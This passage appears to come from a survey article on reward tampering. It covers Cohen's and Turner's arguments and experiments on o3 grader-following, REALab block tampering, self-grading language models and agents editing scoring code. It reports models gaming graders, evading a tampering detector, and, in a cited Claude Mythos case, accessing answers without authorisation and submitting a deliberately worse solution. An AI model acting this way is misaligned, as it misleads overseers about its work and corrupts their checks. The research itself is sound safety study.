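The first four give the agent a reason to test the signal hypothesis and then act on the result. The last two imply that it would succeed even if people tried to stop it.

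A small calculation shows how the fourth assumption depends on the agent's planning horizon. Suppose honest work earns 0.9 per step and the agent gives the signal hypothesis a probability of 1%. Putting a photograph in front of the camera for one step costs 0.9 if only food counts. If the signal is what counts, the agent can earn 1 at that step and every later one. With *N* steps left, the expected gain from the test is

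0.01 · *N* · (1 − 0.9) − 0.99 · 0.9

which is positive once *N* exceeds 891. An agent that plans 10,000 steps ahead runs the test, and one that plans ten steps ahead does not. Cohen accordingly regards short horizons as a straightforward way to cast doubt on the fourth assumption. The third may fail for an agent that has only ever seen chessboards, since "winning produces reward" is then much simpler than a hypothesis about a memory cell in a computer.

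Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, disputes that trained agents pursue reward. Turner calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward, and expects few trained agents to be like this. Reward strengthens the computations that led to it. If a robot earns reward for putting trash in a bin, those computations are mostly about trash, so the robot becomes better at finding and collecting trash. When the robot later discovers the button that delivers reward, its training has given it no tendency to press the button. It also has a reason to avoid the button, as in Hibbard's argument about self-modification, because pressing it would turn the robot into one that neglects trash.

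Turner argues that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, but selects just as strongly for anything that reliably accompanies reward, such as collecting trash. Evolution selected for reproductive success, but people mostly pursue other things. Some theorems guarantee that a learning algorithm finds the policy with the highest reward, but Turner considers their conditions unrealistic, because an agent that tried every action at least once would soon destroy itself.

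Cohen's best reply concerns agents that have to learn new tasks quickly. If an agent keeps facing unfamiliar video games and plays each one fifty times, it has to form hypotheses about what produces reward, test them, and act on the best one to do well. Cohen concludes that any agent that does well across many such settings can pursue reward deliberately, and would find that this strategy works elsewhere too. This is a serious problem for Turner's account, which works best when the same thing, such as trash, accompanies reward throughout training. But in an ordinary game, the score rises with success, so an agent that uses the score to learn what counts as winning might still prefer winning to a faked score. Turner's definition depends on which of the two the agent prefers.

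The best reply to Cohen and colleagues is that their agent is still trying to learn what its goal is, while a trained agent may already have one. If a trained agent values food, it has no reason to test whether the reward signal is what "really" counts, even if the test would take little effort.

In 2023 Turner added a note restricting his essay to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without planning. According to the LessWrong question *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern objected that many other algorithms do target reward. For example, an agent that searches for the plan with the highest predicted reward is designed to pursue predicted reward. Turner had also not analysed language models, which are trained on text about rewards and graders before their reinforcement learning begins. They may therefore already reason about reward,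 and reinforcement learning could strengthen that reasoning.

What a state-based objective could achieve depends on which side is right. If Cohen and colleagues are right, an agent that learns its goal from a signal is likely to end up pursuing the signal, which is a strong reason to define the goal over states instead. If Turner is right, a trained agent may well have goals about states already, but not ones its designers chose. In that case, using a better utility function in training would change which behaviour is strengthened, but the agent might not adopt that function as its goal.

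### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model whose goal is to satisfy its users and one whose goal is a high score behave identically as long as the grader, the process that scores their answers, rewards what users want. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) distinguished these goals by changing what models believed about the grader. They trained one copy of a model on invented documents describing a grader that rewards completing the task at all costs and company leaders who prefer honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They used documents instead of putting this information in the prompt because a model might recognise a statement there as a test.

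They applied this to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved during a stretch of capabilities-focused reinforcement learning with no safety training. The model could finish one task only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
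| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. A similar but less uniform trend appeared in coding tasks, where the documents were about harmless points of style. In a separate open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, training on cheating raised the average shift towards the grader's preference from 33 to 86 points.

These results are evidence against any general claim that reinforcement learning leaves models indifferent to how they are scored. They do not show that o3 was a reward optimiser in Turner's sense, because the rewarded choice was to complete the task, not to collect reward without completing it. Højmark and colleagues also point out that their method cannot distinguish a model that values approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval as a means to something else. A model with a goal about the outside world might satisfy its grader so that training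 does not change that goal. Following the grader is therefore weak evidence about whether a model's ultimate goal concerns percepts or states of the world.

The findings may not carry over to released models either. According to a comment on *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower there than two versions from its training, which the commenter tentatively attributes to safety training. Models also reason about grading outside this environment. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study such reasoning more broadly in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, and OpenAI reports that it increased during capabilities training in o3 and newer models. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution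 because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

### Reward stored in movable blocks

Earlier experiments gave agents a physical way to tamper with their rewards. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built REALab, a simulated 3D world with no secure reward channel. The world stores each reward as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push, carry or throw. Moving one block corrupts the next reading, and moving the other corrupts all later ones.

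Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval, in which an agent asks about one action while carrying out another. In their main task, small apples are worth 1 each, and a large apple behind a locked door is worth 10 and ends the episode. They counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true value by more than 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
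|---|---|---|
| Standard reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Learns from approval of the action it takes | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Receives the true reward directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The two approval agents in the table use policy gradients. With Q-learning, decoupling lowered tampering from 26% to 12%. The agent with direct access to the true reward gained nothing by disturbing the blocks, but it still did so in 6% of episodes. Kumar and colleagues warn that they have no principled way to tell deliberate tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in place, so this agent is a useful baseline.

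The standard agent's reward function took the true number of apples collected directly from the simulation, so it accurately reflected that part of the environment state. The agent still went straight to the blocks and ignored the apples, because it learned from the reward reading rather than from the state. A state-based reward function is therefore not enough to give an agent a state-based objective.

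The detector ended 98% of episodes with a tampering agent that had not trained against it. But an agent that did train against it learned to tamper more gradually, and escaped detection in 46% of episodes. The approval agent without decoupling rarely went out of its way to tamper, but it did tamper when its route to the apples passed a block, as expected from the earlier argument about one-step optimisation.

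Decoupled approval did well under favourable conditions. Its supervisor was a neural network that had learned the task from uncorrupted rewards, so it judged well and could give unlimited answers. Each result averages only two training runs. The agents also had no objective defined on inferred states, so the experiment supports a rival way to prevent tampering.

### Models that score themselves

Language models offer a simpler test, since a designer can let a model choose its own reward. Africa and Ting (2026), in *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, a study first released in November 2025, trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B for 500 rounds on each of three tasks: judging whether film reviews are positive, single-digit arithmetic, and one-sentence news summaries. There were three conditions:

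- **Control.** An external measure of quality sets the reward.
- **Honest.** The model also grades its own answer, but the grade doesn't affect the reward.
- **Selfgrade.** The model's grade is its reward.

Africa and Ting first prove that manipulation is optimal when it always yields the maximum reward of 1 and honest work yields at most *r*, which is below 1. Each step of honest work gives up at least 1 − *r* in reward, and the agent can never recover the loss because no later step can earn more than manipulation does.

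The trained models broadly followed this prediction. On summaries, Llama's reward in the Selfgrade condition rose to about 0.95 while its measured quality stayed near 0.05. In the control condition, both were about 0.20. Grades on summaries exceeded measured quality by about 0.92 in the Selfgrade condition and 0.55 in the Honest condition, so much of the inflation occurred without an incentive. Part of this may come from the measure, which counts words shared with a reference summary and can give a good summary a low score. The difference between the two gaps, about 0.37, is a fairer estimate of how much inflation control over reward added.

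For film reviews, the inflation in the Selfgrade condition was only about 0.20. Mistral still got 75% of its arithmetic right while inflating its grades, so a model can tamper and keep doing the task. The models were small, and the experiment gave them control of the reward. It shows that training can strengthen tampering, but provides little evidence about whether a model would look for a way to gain that control.

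A model can also learn to exploit a separate evaluation step. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model generates solutions and then answers questions about whether they are right, and those answers determine its reward. Accuracy improved at first, but with much longer training it collapsed while the reward kept rising, as the model learned to write wrong solutions that it would later judge correct. Adding correct answers for 1% of the prompts prevented the collapse. This is encouraging for methods that rely on a little trustworthy evidence, though here the designers knew that the added answers were correct.

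In *RewardHackingAgents*, Atinafu and Robin Cohen (2026; not the Cohen cited above) let two open models edit the files of machine-learning projects, including the program that calculates the score. The instructions asked only for a better score. The agents changed the scoring code in about 50% of episodes, but this never succeeded once the researchers calculated the score with a protected copy of the code. Protection increased the typical running time by 25–31%.

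The 50% figure needs careful interpretation because it counts any edit to the scoring code, whatever the reason. Both models had the same rate, and each ran in two set-ups, so one set-up may have accounted for nearly all the edits. A protected copy of the scoring code secures only the calculation. Scripted attacks that read the hidden test answers still succeeded every time unless the researchers also blocked access to those answers.

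Tampering may matter more when an agent modifies its own software. *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents* (2026) points out that such an agent keeps its changes from one round to the next, so damage to its scoring can accumulate. Learning to tamper may also lead to other misbehaviour. Golechha, Black and Bloom, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, describe a 2025 result from Anthropic in which models that learned to exploit flawed coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations.

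### Tampering that doesn't pay

In the experiments above, the agents usually earned more by tampering. *Satisfied, Not Solving*, the grid-world study in which a small penalty restored the task, examined agents that had little to gain. Each agent has three "needs", represented by numbers that start at 0.5 and tend to grow. Finding new views, picking up a key and opening a door each relieve one of them. If *D*ₜ is the sum of their squares at step *t*, the agent's extra reward is the fall in *D*, and over an episode of *T* steps these rewards add up to

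(*D*₀ − *D*₁) + (*D*₁ − *D*₂) + … = *D*₀ − *D*_T ≤ 0.75

Tampering resets all the needs to zero, but the agent's extra reward cannot exceed 0.75 in total, however often it does this. Reaching the goal earns a separate task reward, and in all 200 sampled layouts of each task, some route to the goal earned more than 0.75 overall. An optimal agent would therefore solve the task. In the settings with tampering, the best route found also included one or two resets.

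Trained agents succeeded much less often when the tampering action was available. In the first task, 2 of 80 training runs succeeded with it, compared with 71 of 80 without it. In a second task, 0 of 20 runs succeeded with it and 20 of 20 without it. The failing agents still chose their actions almost at random. An agent that picks randomly among seven actions resets its needs about every seven steps, so it may collect most of the extra reward without learning anything useful.

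The incentive arguments in earlier sections establish what the best policy would do, but training may not produce that policy. Here the best policy solves the task, yet a designer who had proved that tampering cannot replace the task would still end up with agents that fail at it. Turner's argument allows for the opposite case, in which the best policy tampers but training never produces that policy.

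### Predicting reward with a world model

Some trained agents do plan with a learned model of the world, which might seem to make them examples of Hibbard's proposal. DreamerV3, which Danijar Hafner and colleagues introduced in 2023, is a well-known case. It compresses its observations into an internal state *z*, learns to predict how *z* will change, and trains its policy on imagined sequences of states. To score an imagined state, it uses a reward predictor that it has fitted to the rewards it received:

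*r̂*(*z*) ≈ E[*r* | *z*]

The predictor takes a state as input, but it is still trained to predict the observed reward. A model-based utility function *u*(*z*) instead assigns each state the value the designers specified, regardless of the reward observed there.

The photograph example shows the difference. Let *f* be 1 if there is food in the room and *i* be 1 if the image shows food, and suppose the agent's internal state records both correctly. Until the agent tries a photograph, *f* and *i* are always equal, so every predictor of the form

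*r̂* = α*f* + (1 − α)*i*

fits its experience perfectly. If α happens to be 0.5, the agent expects 0.5 from a photograph. Serving a sandwich works 70% of the time and is worth 0.7, so it serves the sandwich. Now suppose it tries the photograph once while exploring and receives a reward of 1. Only α = 0 fits this experience. The photograph is now worth 1, and the agent prefers it while knowing perfectly well that there is no food. Improving the world model would not help, because the model is already right about both the food and the reward.

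One remedy is to stop updating the reward predictor before the agent can tamper. Uesato and colleagues describe current-reward-function optimisation in similar terms. The designers fit a model of the world and a model of reward to recorded data, then train the policy only inside those models, so nothing the policy does in the simulation can alter the reward model. But α might already be close to 0, since the recorded data don't determine it. A frozen predictor also cannot learn from later corrections.

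The architecture that Yann LeCun proposed in 2022 is closer to a model-based utility function. The designers build in an "intrinsic cost" that training cannot change, and a critic learns to predict later values of that cost. The agent looks for actions that it predicts will lead to low-cost states. A false reward signal cannot redefine the goal, because the intrinsic cost is not fitted to a reward signal. However, the cost depends on a learned representation of the world, so the designers still have to find the part of that representation that corresponds to food.

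Cohen argues that Everitt and colleagues' remedy for input tampering, computing reward from the agent's beliefs, would require designers to write a perfect model of the world by hand. That seems too strong, since such a reward can use a learned model if the designers can find the right quantity in it. But no experiment described here meets that condition outside a toy world.

No published experiment seems to give both kinds of world-model agent a chance to tamper and compare the results. The robot planners discussed earlier score predicted states by their distance from a goal image, but their tests gave them no way to fake the image. A fair comparison would give two agents the same world model and the same opportunity to tamper, with one maximising predicted reward and the other maximising a fixed function of the state. It would also have to continue after the agents had tampered at least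 once, because the reward predictor would not learn that tampering increases reward until then.
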